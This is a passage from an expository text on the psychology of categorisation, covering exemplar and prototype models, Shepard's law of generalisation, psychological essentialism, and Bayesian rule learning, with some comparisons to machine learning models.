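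It is less obvious how stored exemplars could explain good performance on a prototype that nobody has seen. In a simple example, four exemplars lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the prototype lies at (0, 0), and distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical differences. The prototype is at distance 1 from all four exemplars, while each exemplar is at distance 0 from itself and 2 from the other three. A new distortion at (½, ½), which is as far from the prototype as the exemplars are, is at distance 1 from two exemplars and 2 from the other two. The summed similarity of each item to the four exemplars is as follows.

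| Item | Sensitivity 2 | Sensitivity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored exemplar | 1.05 | 1.41 |
| Prototype, never shown | 0.54 | 1.47 |
| New distortion | 0.31 | 1.01 |

With sensitivity 1, the unseen prototype has a slightly higher total than any of the stored exemplars, and the new distortion has the lowest. As long as other categories are about equally far from all these points, this order matches the results of the dot experiments. The prototype's total is high because it is close to everything in memory, and the calculation never stores or computes an average.

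The model also fits forgetting, which Medin and Schaffer treat as a loss of distinctiveness, so that stored items seem more alike. This corresponds here to a fall in the sensitivity, c. When c is 2, the old patterns are far ahead of the prototype, but when c is 1 they have lost their lead. A single store of memories that grow less distinct therefore produces the faster forgetting of old patterns, which had looked like good evidence for a separate, longer-lasting summary.

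### Shepard's law of generalisation

Work outside category research supports the exponential curve in Nosofsky's model. Psychologists had long known that people and animals that learn a response to one stimulus also give it, less reliably, to similar ones. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, Shepard (1987) proposed that, to a good approximation, the probability of generalising falls exponentially with distance, whatever the stimuli.

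Distance here means psychological distance. Two shades a given wavelength apart may look very different or almost the same, so Shepard inferred the distances from people's responses. He arranged the stimuli in a space so that pairs with more generalisation between them were closer together. This procedure assumes only that generalisation falls as distance grows, not that it follows a particular curve, so the exponential shape is a finding rather than a consequence of how the distances were defined.

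Shepard also offered a reason for it, which *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) restates. Suppose a bird eats a berry of a certain shade and finds it sweet. Berries within some range of shades are sweet, but the bird knows only that the range includes this shade, not how wide it is or where it lies. If the range is 10 units wide and could be anywhere that includes the berry, the chance that it also includes a shade 2 units away is 8/10. For a shade 10 units away, the chance is zero. Since the bird doesn't know the width, it has to average over all the possible widths. Narrow ranges stop contributing to the average at short distances and wide ones at longer distances, so the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. If the widths, before any tasting, follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the average is exactly e^(−distance/m).

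On this view, generalising by similarity is a sensible response to having very little information. It requires an inductive bias, the assumption that sweet shades form one connected range. Shepard suggested that evolution may have supplied this bias. Shepard and Kannappan add that the curve should change as the learner meets more cases, approaching the actual probability of sweetness at each shade. A learner could therefore show a graded response after one berry and a sharp boundary after a hundred.

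The law has held in varied settings. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* found the predicted curve when bees generalised across distances from a landmark and directions to it. In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, people made up their own names for unfamiliar objects, and the chance that two objects got the same name fell exponentially with their dissimilarity. Much of the earlier evidence came from simple laboratory stimuli, so *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) tested the law on three sets of natural images, using judgements from 2,406 people in the United States, and found that it held there too.

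### Whether people store an abstraction at all

Shepard's law describes how generalisation behaves, but it is not enough by itself to show whether people use prototypes or exemplars. *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* shows that a small network model of human learning also produces a roughly exponential curve, although it represents patterns by their features and pairs of features and does not store individual past instances.

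J. David Smith and John Paul Minda returned to the dot patterns and concluded that people relied more on stored summaries, or prototypes, than on exemplars. Others have proposed that the mind has several systems, one of which learns rules. Nosofsky and Johansen reply that a single exemplar model can reproduce many of the findings that seemed to require rules or prototypes, as long as similarity can vary with context. For example, a person who attends to only one feature will treat items that share it as identical, and so will seem to be following a rule about that feature.

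This reply succeeds partly because the model's attention weights and sensitivity can be adjusted to fit a wide range of results, which makes any one good fit less impressive. Medin and Schaffer also originally allowed that people have information about categories as such, in addition to stored instances, and denied only that people use it to classify things.

The attention weights are another reason to think that an exemplar learner abstracts. Setting the weight on colour to zero when sorting triangles is abstraction, because it discards an incidental detail, and it is general, because it applies to every triangle, old or new. The exemplar model stores no summary of the category, but a learner can know which features count without one.

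A 2026 dispute about language models shows how hard it is to settle such questions from a model's outputs alone. Jasper Jian and Christopher Manning had tracked the words that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, predicted after different verbs during its training. Its predictions began to differ between verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", and verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk", about 50 training steps before they began to differ between verbs within each group. A simple word-counting program showed the reverse order. Jian and Manning concluded that the language model learns abstract classes first.

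Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, asked whether a learner with no abstractions could show the same order. They simulated 71 verbs in two classes, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and a learner that kept a separate tally for each verb and never compared one verb with another. After n observations of a verb, the learner's estimate of the probability that a given word follows it was

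(count + k) / (n + 1,000k)

where the count is how often that word has followed the verb so far. The number k controls how cautious the learner is. Before any observations, every word has a probability of 0.001. If k is 0.001, a single observation raises the observed word's probability to about 0.5. If k is 1, it rises only to about 0.002.

When k was 0.1 or less, individual differences between verbs appeared before class differences in at least 98% of runs. When k was 0.5, the two orders were about equally common. When k was 1, class differences came first in 70% of runs and individual differences in 17%. In a version without random noise, class differences came first in 85% of runs, even though these learners, like all the others, only memorised.

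Jian and Manning's definitions of the two events explain this. They counted a class difference as soon as verbs were reliably closer to their own class than to the other, however small the distances, but counted differences within a class only once they exceeded a fixed size. A cautious learner's distances all grow slowly from nearly zero, so it passes the relative test while they are still far below the fixed threshold. A learner that reacts strongly to each observation passes the threshold at once, because the first few words it receives happen to vary from verb to verb.

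Houghton and Kapatsinski note that GPT-2 may still learn abstractions first, and that their result only removes one piece of evidence for this. The simulated verbs were artificial, and the study did not test people. Its learners are also simpler than Nosofsky's model because they never compare a new item with stored ones. They could do nothing useful with a verb they had not seen, whereas a person who uses exemplars can classify a new dot pattern. The simulations therefore show that a memoriser can produce one sign of abstraction during learning, but they do not show that memorising is enough for generalisation.

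Houghton and Kapatsinski also suggest that abstraction and item-by-item knowledge may not be real alternatives for systems that spread what they learn over many shared numbers. Part of knowing "give" is knowing that it behaves like "sell" and unlike "go". Knowledge of the individual verb therefore already includes knowledge of its class, and it may be impossible to say that one was learned before the other.

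### Grading by resemblance

Much of human categorising is therefore graded generalisation by similarity, whether people compare new items with summaries, with instances or with both. This weakens the contrast between people, who are supposed to grasp what makes something a bird, and machines, which are supposed only to match new cases to old ones. Some researchers describe trained neural networks in similar terms, as making weighted comparisons with their training examples. The evidence that people categorise by similarity is strongest for unfamiliar patterns in the laboratory and for everyday nouns such as "furniture", and weaker for categories with exact conditions for membership. People also look for rules. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), many participants adopted a simple rule before they learned its exceptions.

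Things also have to be similar in a particular respect, as Husserl objected to the empiricists. A thin triangle standing on its point looks more like a splinter than like the triangles in a textbook. Someone who gives most weight to overall outline will reject it, while someone who gives nearly all the weight to the number of straight sides will accept it. The formulas can produce a prediction from either set of weights. Fitting an exemplar model to people's answers can find good weights for a particular task, but it does not explain why a child who has seen five triangles should start counting sides.

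## Belief in hidden essences and causes

Similarity can group a thin triangle with the textbook ones only if the number of sides already counts for more than the outline. In 1985, the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin turned this into a general objection to explaining categories by similarity. They observed that a plum and a lawnmower have endlessly many properties in common: both take up space, neither can hear, both weigh less than ten tonnes, less than eleven tonnes, and so on. A lack of shared properties therefore can't explain why nobody puts them in one category. Murphy and Medin thought that people use their beliefs about how the world works to pick out the properties that matter.

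In *Similarity and Categorization*, Hampton explains this idea with a comparison to medicine. Doctors first recognise a syndrome, a group of symptoms that tend to occur together, and a patient with only some of the symptoms is a borderline case. Once they discover the microbe responsible, they can define a disease by it. The patients and their symptoms have not changed, but the borderline cases are now those with unclear test results. Murphy and Medin in effect claimed that everyday concepts work more like diseases than like syndromes.

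### Between a coin and a pizza

In 1989 the psychologist Lance Rips looked for things that people would judge more similar to one category but more likely to belong to another. In one experiment he described a round object midway in size between the largest US quarter (the 25-cent coin) and the smallest pizza that people could imagine. *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments* (Thibaut and Dupont, 1997) gives the example of a three-inch object, midway between a one-inch quarter and a five-inch pizza. On problems of this kind, 63% of the people asked what the object was chose the category whose members vary in size, such as pizzas. Of the people asked instead which category it was more similar to, 69% chose the category with a fixed size, such as quarters.

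The obvious explanation is that people know the law fixes the size of a quarter, whereas a cook can make a pizza as small as she likes. This is knowledge of what could happen, not just a tally of the coins and pizzas a person has seen. But the experiment doesn't prove that people used this knowledge. A similarity model that measures distance relative to how much each category varies would also select the pizza, because quarters hardly vary in size.

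The result is also fragile. When Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment, 67% of choices in the sorting task went to the variable category, but the similarity judgements split evenly. When they added that the object was silver-coloured, 77% put it with the coins and 74% judged it more similar to them, so the two judgements no longer diverged.

Thibaut and Dupont separated sorting from similarity judgments more clearly, using invented shapes. Every shape in one category had one leg on the left and three on the right, and every shape in the other had two pairs of legs. Many of the shapes also had an eye-catching top, which was like a mushroom in the first category and angular in the second. After learning the categories, 22 students judged new shapes that combined the legs of one category with the top of the other. Of the 11 students who had seen no such mixture during learning,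 10 sorted the new shapes by their legs but judged them more similar to the category with the same top. Only 2 of the 11 who had already seen two mixed shapes did so. Thibaut and Dupont conclude that sorting and judging similarity may be the same process, applied to different features.

That conclusion keeps a role for similarity but doesn't explain how people choose the features. *The Differential Effects of Causes on Categorization and Similarity* reports a more direct experiment, in which knowing how a category's attributes cause one another affected people's sorting much more than their similarity judgements. The effect appeared with richly described items, although rich descriptions had removed it in Smith and Sloman's experiment.

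### The raccoon and the skunk

Frank Keil, an American developmental psychologist, told children stories in which something changes its appearance completely. In one, which the science-video publisher JoVE describes, doctors turn a raccoon into a black animal with a white stripe and implant glands that make it smell like a skunk. In another, someone turns a tyre into a shoe. The children then had to say what the thing was now. An answer scored 1 if the thing had become the new kind, 2 if the child was undecided, and 3 if it was still the old kind. Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, estimated the average scores from the graphs in Keil's 1989 book:

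| School year (average age) | Biological kinds | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten (5 years 8 months) | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| Second grade (7 years 6 months) | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Fourth grade (9 years 9 months) | 2.8 | 1.3 |

By about age nine, nearly all the children said the animal was still a raccoon, although it looked and smelled like a skunk. Children of every age tended to accept that the tyre had become a shoe. A model that compares only visible features and smells would call the animal a skunk whether it was modelling the youngest children or the oldest.

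Asplin repeated the experiment with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults, and found the same pattern but far lower scores. For familiar animals and plants, the average final scores were 1.02, 1.35 and 1.78, so even the adults were nearer to "skunk" than to "raccoon". She suspects that differences in the interviews explain the lower scores. Keil's interviewers challenged the children's answers and often told them what kind of parents and babies the animal had. Asplin's interviewers followed a script and asked the participants what babies it would have. Scores on that question were higher, from 1.48 among the seven-year-olds to 2.27 among the adults. Eight people, four of them adults, consistently said that the animal had changed kind but would have babies of the old kind.

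Asplin also used animals that were new to the participants, such as the hoatzin, a bird that climbs trees with its wings. People treated these much like familiar animals. She concludes that they were applying a general rule about living things, since they had no memories of hoatzins to rely on. This is plausible, but with so many scores close to 1, the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference between familiar and new animals.

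### Kind against appearance

Younger children do better when asked about a hidden property than when asked what a thing is. Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, showed four-year-olds sets of three pictures. In one set, the experimenter called a tropical fish and a shark "fish" and a dolphin "dolphin". She said that the tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and that the dolphin pops above the water, and asked which the shark does. The shark looked like the dolphin. Adults had rated such look-alike pairs 5.49 out of 7 for similarity, and same-kind pairs 2.46.

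With no information about the other pictures, children chose the right answer 53% of the time, which is about chance. The other conditions gave these results:

| What the children had to decide | Answers that followed the kind |
|---|---|
| Hidden property, kind and appearance agree | 88% |
| Hidden property, kind and appearance conflict | 68% |
| The same conflict, with different names for the kind | 63% |
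| Which coloured dot to put on the picture | 57% |
| A property that depends on appearance, such as weight | 49% |

In the main test, 37% of the children consistently based their answers on kind, and none consistently based them on appearance. Adults based their answers to similar questions on kind 86% of the time.

The children may still have been using similarity, with the shared word "fish" as one more thing the two pictures had in common. Gelman and Markman tried to exclude this by replacing the shared word with pairs such as "rabbit" and "bunny" or "rose" and "flower". The children still followed the kind more often than chance (63%). They did not do so reliably when choosing coloured dots, for which the kind is irrelevant (57%), but Gelman and Markman acknowledge that the two figures are close. The last row of the table is better evidence that the children were selective. With the same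 sort of pictures and shared names, they did not on average favour the kind when the question was about weight or visibility at night.

The study used only natural categories, such as squirrels and gold, so it could not show whether children treat these differently from artefacts. In later experiments, Gelman asked children whether a fact about one apple, such as that it has pectin inside, was also true of other apples, a banana or a stereo. Even the youngest children put some limits on how far they generalised, but preschoolers drew few principled distinctions.

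### Essences and explanations

Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed in 1989 that people act as if each thing had an essence, an underlying nature that makes it what it is. They called this psychological essentialism. It differs from Locke's doctrine of real essence because it concerns what people believe, whether or not the essence exists. People need not know what the essence is. A person's concept "raccoon" may contain only a placeholder, the belief that something inside raccoons, which an expert might be able to specify, makes them raccoons and gives them their ringed tails. Susan Gelman has developed the idea in research on children. Šekrst and Skansi (2022), in *Machine learning and essentialism*, recount one of her examples, in which preschoolers told about a newborn kangaroo that goes to live with goats typically say that it will be good at hopping and will have a pouch.

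The theory view of concepts, which Murphy and Medin defended, is broader. It holds that a concept belongs to a network of beliefs about causes, and that a feature's importance depends on its place in that network. In their example, a party guest jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on. People conclude that he is drunk because that would explain what he did, though hardly anyone's idea of drunkenness includes jumping into pools. The theory need not be scientific or even conscious, and it need not involve an essence. For example, people can know that the mint controls the size of quarters without believing that quarters have a hidden nature.

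Such beliefs help with cases unlike anything a person has seen, such as a newly hatched blackbird. Suppose someone knows adult blackbirds and newborn mice but has never seen a nestling. The nestling is pink, bare, tiny and blind, and cannot stand. It shares all five features with a newborn mouse and differs only in having a beak, which is all it shares with an adult blackbird. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3 in the context model, the nestling's similarity is 0.3 to the mouse and 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, to the blackbird. If these are the person's only two memories, the model predicts that they will call it a bird less than 1% of the time.

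But she saw it hatch from a blackbird's egg, and she believes that whatever makes blackbirds grow feathers passes from parent to chick. So she expects it to grow wings and black or brown feathers, not fur. She also has a reason to ignore its bare pink skin, because a bird would look like that before its feathers grew. The context model can also classify the creature as a bird if it includes parentage as a feature. If a mismatch in parentage scores 0.001, the similarity to the mouse drops to 0.0003 and the chance of "bird" rises to about 89%. But the model doesn't explain why parentage should carry so much weight here and much less when the question is whether the creature can fly today, whereas her causal belief explains both.

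*Like father like son* argues that earlier studies were inconclusive about whether preschoolers understand inheritance, because a child must not only expect dogs to have puppies but also understand that reproduction is responsible for the resemblance between parents and offspring. A four-year-old might expect a kangaroo to hop simply because it is a kangaroo, without understanding the role of reproduction.

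### Are essences needed?

The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in 2000 that psychologists could explain these results without assuming that anyone believes in essences. He proposed that people believe in causal laws connecting kinds with their properties, such as "something about being a raccoon causes a ringed tail". A child who hears that one fish breathes underwater infers that being a fish causes this, and applies the law to the shark. In Keil's story, surgery caused the white stripe, not whatever causes it in skunks, so the stripe is no evidence that the animal is a skunk. The child has no other reason to think it has stopped being a raccoon.

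Essentialists can answer that "something about being a raccoon" is another name for the placeholder. But they also hold that people believe one hidden thing both causes the ringed tail and makes the animal a raccoon. Strevens assumes only that people believe something about being a raccoon causes the tail, and he allows different properties to have different causes. His explanation assumes less, and neither Keil's results nor Gelman and Markman's require more.

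Hampton's own experiments suggest that many people don't treat a hidden nature as decisive. He described an animal whose parents were both zebras but which, after being fed a special experimental diet while it was growing, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of his participants agreed that it was really a zebra. An essentialist could say that a diet during development, unlike plastic surgery, might alter an animal's insides. But this makes the theory harder to test, since any change of verdict could then be explained by a belief that the essence had changed.

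Gelman and Meyer (2010) argue in *Child categorization* that commonsense theories shape children's categories from an early age, alongside similarity and simple association. This mixed view fits Gelman and Markman's results better than a view based only on theories or only on similarity and association. The four-year-olds in their study followed appearance rather than kind on about a third of questions, and the adults did so on 14%.

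### Where the belief misleads

Biologists have not found an essence in each species. Members of a species differ in their genes, no set of visible traits belongs to all tigers and only tigers, and one species can change into another so gradually that the new species has no first member. A belief in essences makes natural selection hard to understand. Dark moths replaced pale ones in the sooty woods of industrial England because birds ate more of the pale ones, so the proportions in the population changed. Someone who thinks all the moths share one nature is likely to imagine all of them, or all their offspring, turning darker together.

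The reasoning that gives the right answer about the kangaroo can give wrong answers about groups of people, and these mistakes can do harm. Šekrst and Skansi note Gelman's finding that five-year-olds expect a child switched at birth to speak the language of its birth parents. Adults have made similar mistakes about race, attributing to inborn nature what came from upbringing or law.

If species have no essences, something else must explain why a fact about one tiger is such a good guide to the next. From the late 1980s, the American philosopher Richard Boyd described a natural kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. For tigers, the mechanisms include interbreeding, common descent and a shared way of developing. No single property is necessary, so a three-legged white tiger is still a tiger, and borderline cases are to be expected.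 Boyd's clusters look like Wittgenstein's family resemblances, but include a cause for the resemblance. That cause gives people a reason to expect a new tiger to have the usual organs, and to be careful about generalising a property that has a different mechanism, such as a child's first language.

Boyd's critics point out that a caterpillar has little in common with the butterfly it becomes, and that in some species the males and females look like different animals. The cluster therefore has to include facts about how properties vary with age and sex. Many biologists also think that descent alone determines which species an organism belongs to. On their view, an animal on another planet that had every property in the tiger cluster would not be a tiger.

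Boyd's account describes what kinds are, and psychological essentialism describes what people think about them, so both can be right. People believed that gold had a hidden nature long before physicists discovered protons. They believed the same of jade, until a French chemist showed in 1863 that the name covered two different minerals. The belief led to a discovery in both cases, but it was true only of gold.

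A program can sort examples correctly without identifying a hidden essence that they share. Šekrst and Skansi argue that when a program learns from labelled examples, the categories come from the people who wrote the labels. A program that learned to label photographs "jade" without error would have learned how people use the word, even though the word covers two different minerals.

Recent experiments have begun to test how machine learning models reason about kinds. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) repeated a 2002 experiment in which Gelman and colleagues told people that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" have an unfamiliar property, then asked whether a particular bear has it. Four-year-olds and adults were most likely to say yes after "all bears" and least likely after "some bears", with "bears" in between. The 2026 study first checked whether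 ten fairly small models that take both pictures and text could identify what was in a picture and understood "all" and "some". At least two passed both checks, and the two given the main test showed the same order as people. Inside these models, "every bear" also produced a pattern of numbers close to that for "all bears".

The two models had therefore learned how far a statement about a kind extends, which is part of what children use when they reason about sharks. They could have learned this from text by people who already reason this way. The bear in these questions also looked like a bear, so the models never had to choose between kind and appearance, whereas the children in Keil's study did with the raccoon.

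## Inferring a rule from a few examples

A child shown five triangles that all rest on a flat base cannot tell from these examples whether the base matters. Both "three straight sides" and "three straight sides, one of them level" fit all five. Many psychologists think that people choose between such rules by weighing probabilities. In their view, the learner starts with a set of candidate rules, finds some more plausible than others, and considers how likely these particular examples would be if each rule were correct. The method is called Bayesian, after Thomas Bayes, whose theorem shows how to revise a probability given new evidence.

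### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum tested the idea with a guessing game. A hidden computer program accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees one or more accepted numbers, which the program has picked at random, and judges how likely the program is to accept others. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people overwhelmingly settle on the powers of two, although "even numbers" also fits.

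A Bayesian model of the player starts with a hypothesis space, the set of rules she can consider. Each rule has a prior, its probability before she sees any examples, and a likelihood, the probability of drawing these examples if the rule is true. If a rule fits k numbers, a random draw from them produces each one with probability 1/k, so n draws have a likelihood of (1/k)ⁿ. If any example doesn't fit the rule, the likelihood is zero.

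There are 50 even numbers from 1 to 100, and six powers of two from 2 to 64. The chance of drawing 16 at random is therefore 1/50 if the rule is "even numbers" and 1/6 if it is "powers of two", so this one example favours "powers of two" by about 8 to 1. Four examples that are all powers of two favour that rule by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. These examples also fit "even numbers", but four random even numbers would hardly ever all be powers of two. Tenenbaum calls this preference for smaller sets the size principle.

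Bayes' theorem multiplies each rule's likelihood by its prior, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The prior is essential because likelihood alone would always favour the bare list of examples, which is the smallest set that fits. "Only 2, 8, 16 and 64" has four members, so its likelihood is (6/4)⁴, or about 5, times that of the powers of two. A player who started out thinking this odd rule a thousand times less plausible than the powers of two will still prefer the powers of two by about 200 to 1. If she gave every possible set of numbers the same prior, she would have no more reason to expect 32 than 87, and could generalise no better than the learners in the no-free-lunch theorem.

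Finally, the player averages over the rules instead of choosing one. The probability that the program accepts a new number is the total probability of the rules that include it. Suppose she considers only three rules, and at first finds them equally plausible: even numbers, powers of two, and numbers from 10 to 20. After she sees 16, their probabilities are 0.07, 0.60 and 0.33. Her predictions are then as follows.

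| New number | After 16 | After 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 18 | 0.40 | 0.0002 |
| 17 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 87 | 0 | 0 |

The first column looks like a judgement of similarity, and the second looks like someone following a rule, but the same calculation produces both.

Tenenbaum's eight participants behaved much like this. After 16 alone, they gave most numbers similar ratings, with 8 slightly ahead of 9, and 17 ahead of 87. After the four powers of two, their ratings were close to 0 or 1. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple mathematical rule, the ratings fell gradually as numbers got further from the examples. In the model, the fall is gradual because many similar intervals remain possible, much as in Shepard's explanation of the berries. "From 16 to 23" has eight members and "from 15 to 24" has ten, so four examples favour the narrower interval by only about 2.4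 to 1.

His full model had 5,083 hypotheses and accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. Without the size principle, it became a pure similarity model and accounted for 74%. When it always chose the smallest fitting set instead of averaging, it became a pure rule model and accounted for 47%. The long dispute over whether people use rules or similarity may therefore be partly about two ends of one process, but an experiment with eight people and a few tidy sets of numbers cannot settle it.

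### Three Dalmatians

Learning a word poses the same problem. If someone points at a Dalmatian and says "fep", the word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. Seeing two more Dalmatians called "fep" leaves all three meanings open, since every Dalmatian is also a dog and an animal. A learner who only ruled out meanings that the examples contradict would therefore learn nothing from the extra two. But if "fep" meant dog, three randomly chosen feps would probably not all be Dalmatians, so the size principle predicts that learners will favour the narrow meaning.

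Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, tested this prediction on 22 adults and on children aged three and four. Participants saw one or three objects with a new name and said which other objects the name applied to. The table gives results from the adult experiment and the second of two experiments with children. It uses dogs as the example, but the figures are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles. The children saw terriers where the adults saw Dalmatians.

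| Examples of the word | Adults: other breeds | Adults: other animals | Children: other breeds | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three breeds of dog | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three kinds of animal | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

In this experiment the children heard the name three times even when they saw only one object. They still generalised more narrowly from three similar objects than from one, so they were not just counting how often they heard the word.

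Spencer, Perone and colleagues challenged this interpretation. In their experiments, people narrowed the meaning only when they saw the three examples side by side, which suggested that the narrowing came from visual comparison and memory. *Still Suspicious* (Lewis and Frank, 2018) reported 12 experiments with 600 adults that reproduced both teams' results. The narrowing also appeared when the examples came one at a time, as long as people had first done the trials with a single example. If the trials with three examples came first, the effect disappeared or reversed. Lewis and Frank think that these people still had the earlier examples in mind when they saw the single one. That explanation is reasonable and consistent with a real effect in adults, but it also implies that people's judgements depend on more than the examples in front of them.

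The size principle also depends on how the examples were chosen. If the learner picks out three Dalmatians herself and asks whether each is a fep, the answer is certain to be "yes" under all three meanings, so it favours none of them. Lewis and Frank cite experiments in which people narrowed a word's meaning only when a teacher who knew it had chosen the examples. The principle can mislead a learner too. A child whose picture books show only triangles with flat bases gets more evidence for "three sides and a flat base" with every page, unless she has a strong prior against that rule or suspects that the books leave some triangles out.

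### Rules as short formulas

In the number game, the modeller lists the rules in advance. A more flexible learner could build them from a few basic terms. Psychologists have studied this with Boolean categories, which combine yes-or-no features.

In 1961 Roger Shepard, who later proposed the law of generalisation, worked with Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins on eight objects that differed in shape, colour and size. Apart from swapping one feature for another, there are only six ways to divide such objects into two groups of four. Four of the six types look like this:

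| Type | Example of a category | Features mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| I | Black | 1 |
| II | Black and triangular, or white and circular | 4 |
| V | Black and either large or triangular; or white, small and circular | 6 |
| VI | Black, and either large and triangular or small and circular; or white, and either large and circular or small and triangular | 10 |

Types III, IV and V are single-feature rules with exceptions. People find type I easiest to learn and type VI hardest. Shepard's team also found type II easier than the three types with exceptions, but later studies have not always reproduced this. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, treat types II to V as about equally difficult.

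The last column of the table gives each category's Boolean complexity, which is the number of features mentioned in the shortest formula that defines it using only "and", "or" and "not". In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) asked whether this measure could explain why some concepts are harder to learn. His participants learned to recognise "species" of drawn amoebas that differed in features such as the shape and size of their nuclei (Chater, 2000, *The logic of human learning*). The longer the shortest formula, the harder people found the category, and this held across a much larger range of categories than Shepard's six.

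*The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* presents this as a challenge to theories in which people only store exemplars. But an exemplar learner who attends only to colour will also find type I easy. The finding shows that short rules are easy to learn, but not that people have formulas in their heads. A rule's complexity also depends on the vocabulary used to state it, which is the difficulty Nelson Goodman raised with "grue". When "if and only if" is a basic term, type II becomes "black if and only if triangular" and mentions two features instead of four.

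Noah Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) turned the preference for short rules into a prior. Their Rational Rules model builds each rule through a series of random choices. Longer rules need more choices, so they start out less probable. If each extra feature divided the prior by 4, for example, a rule with one feature would start 64 times as probable as a rule with four. The learner would then try a one-feature rule such as "black" first and turn to longer rules when the examples contradicted it.

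### Learning a character from one example

In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum extended this approach from formulas to programs that draw. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In their best-known test, a person or a machine saw one example of a new character and had to find a second drawing of it among drawings of 20 characters from the same alphabet.

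Their model represented a character as a small program that specified its strokes, the simpler pen movements within each stroke, and how the strokes joined. Given an image, it searched for programs that could plausibly have drawn it, then asked which of the 20 candidates those programs would explain best. The error rates were:

| Learner | Errors in 2015 |
|---|---|
| The drawing-program model | 3.3% |
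| People | 4.5% |
| A network trained to compare pairs of images | 8.0% |
| A standard image network | 13.5% |

To read a new character, the model relied on one example and on what it had already learned from 30 other alphabets about how people form strokes. That earlier training used recordings of the pen's movements as well as finished images. The model's advantage came from a good prior, much of it learned from data.

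In 2017 Pranav Shyam and colleagues reported a network that chose the right image out of 20 with an error rate of 1.5%, lower than the human rate. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum replied in a 2019 review that many researchers had adopted easier versions of the test. They also found less progress on their other tasks, such as drawing new examples of a character or inventing one to suit an alphabet. The image test therefore no longer separates people from networks, but it covered only part of what the three had meant by learning a character.

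### Where people depart from the models

Lake, Jagadish and Jiang wanted to find out what Bayesian models miss about people. They first trained a neural network on many small tasks that a Bayesian model generated, until the network gave nearly the same answers as the model. They then adjusted the network to fit people's answers. Any improvement in its predictions on new problems points to something the Bayesian model left out.

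For the number game, they had people's yes-or-no judgements about 255 sets of examples. They used 178 sets for the adjustment and kept 51 for the final test, where the hybrid's predictions correlated at 0.81 with people's answers. The correlation was 0.66 for the original Bayesian model and 0.54 for a network trained only on people's answers. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variation, far less than in Tenenbaum's small study, so the Bayesian model does much better on a few carefully chosen sets than on a wide range of them.

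After 66 and 78, for instance, the Bayesian model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" only 0.05. The size principle produces this gap. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only 16 multiples of 6, so the two examples favour "multiples of 6" by a factor of (50/16)², or about 10. Most people overlook the multiples of 6 or find them less compelling, and the hybrid's predictions fit "even numbers" best. After 8, 80 and 48, people accept many other numbers that end in 8, even though 80 does not. A strict likelihood gives "ends in 8" a probability of zero as soon as 80 appears, and no prior could raise it above zero.

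People also favoured simple rules for logical categories. For example, when the correct rule was "the largest blue object in the set", some people accepted blue objects that were not the largest. The rules that best described the hybrid's answers used on average 2.2 fewer operations than those that best described the network's answers before its adjustment. In another task, people worked out what invented instructions meant from 14 examples. This work builds on meta-learning for compositionality, which trains networks on many small tasks so that they learn to combine known parts.

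In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found similar tendencies using a different method. They studied people's mistakes on ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small changes to a program for the correct rule. The researchers then ran the changed programs and kept those that produced the same wrong answer, allowing up to two cells to differ in larger grids.

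In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third. The team found at least one matching program for 49% of the 7,402 wrong attempts in its analysis. In about 21% of the attempts with a matching program, the program fitted some of the examples but not all. In another 1.7%, it fitted every example and differed from the correct rule only on the test grid, so solvers could not have ruled it out from the examples.

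On the puzzles with human-written solutions, the programs for people's mistakes were 19% shorter than the correct ones. Part of this difference arises because the method can shorten programs but not lengthen them. When the team asked for variants that still gave the right answer, these were 5% shorter, so most of the difference seems to reflect the mistakes themselves. The results exclude the half of the mistakes that the method could not reproduce. The method also often found more than one program for the same answer, so a matching program is only a possible account of the rule a person had in mind.

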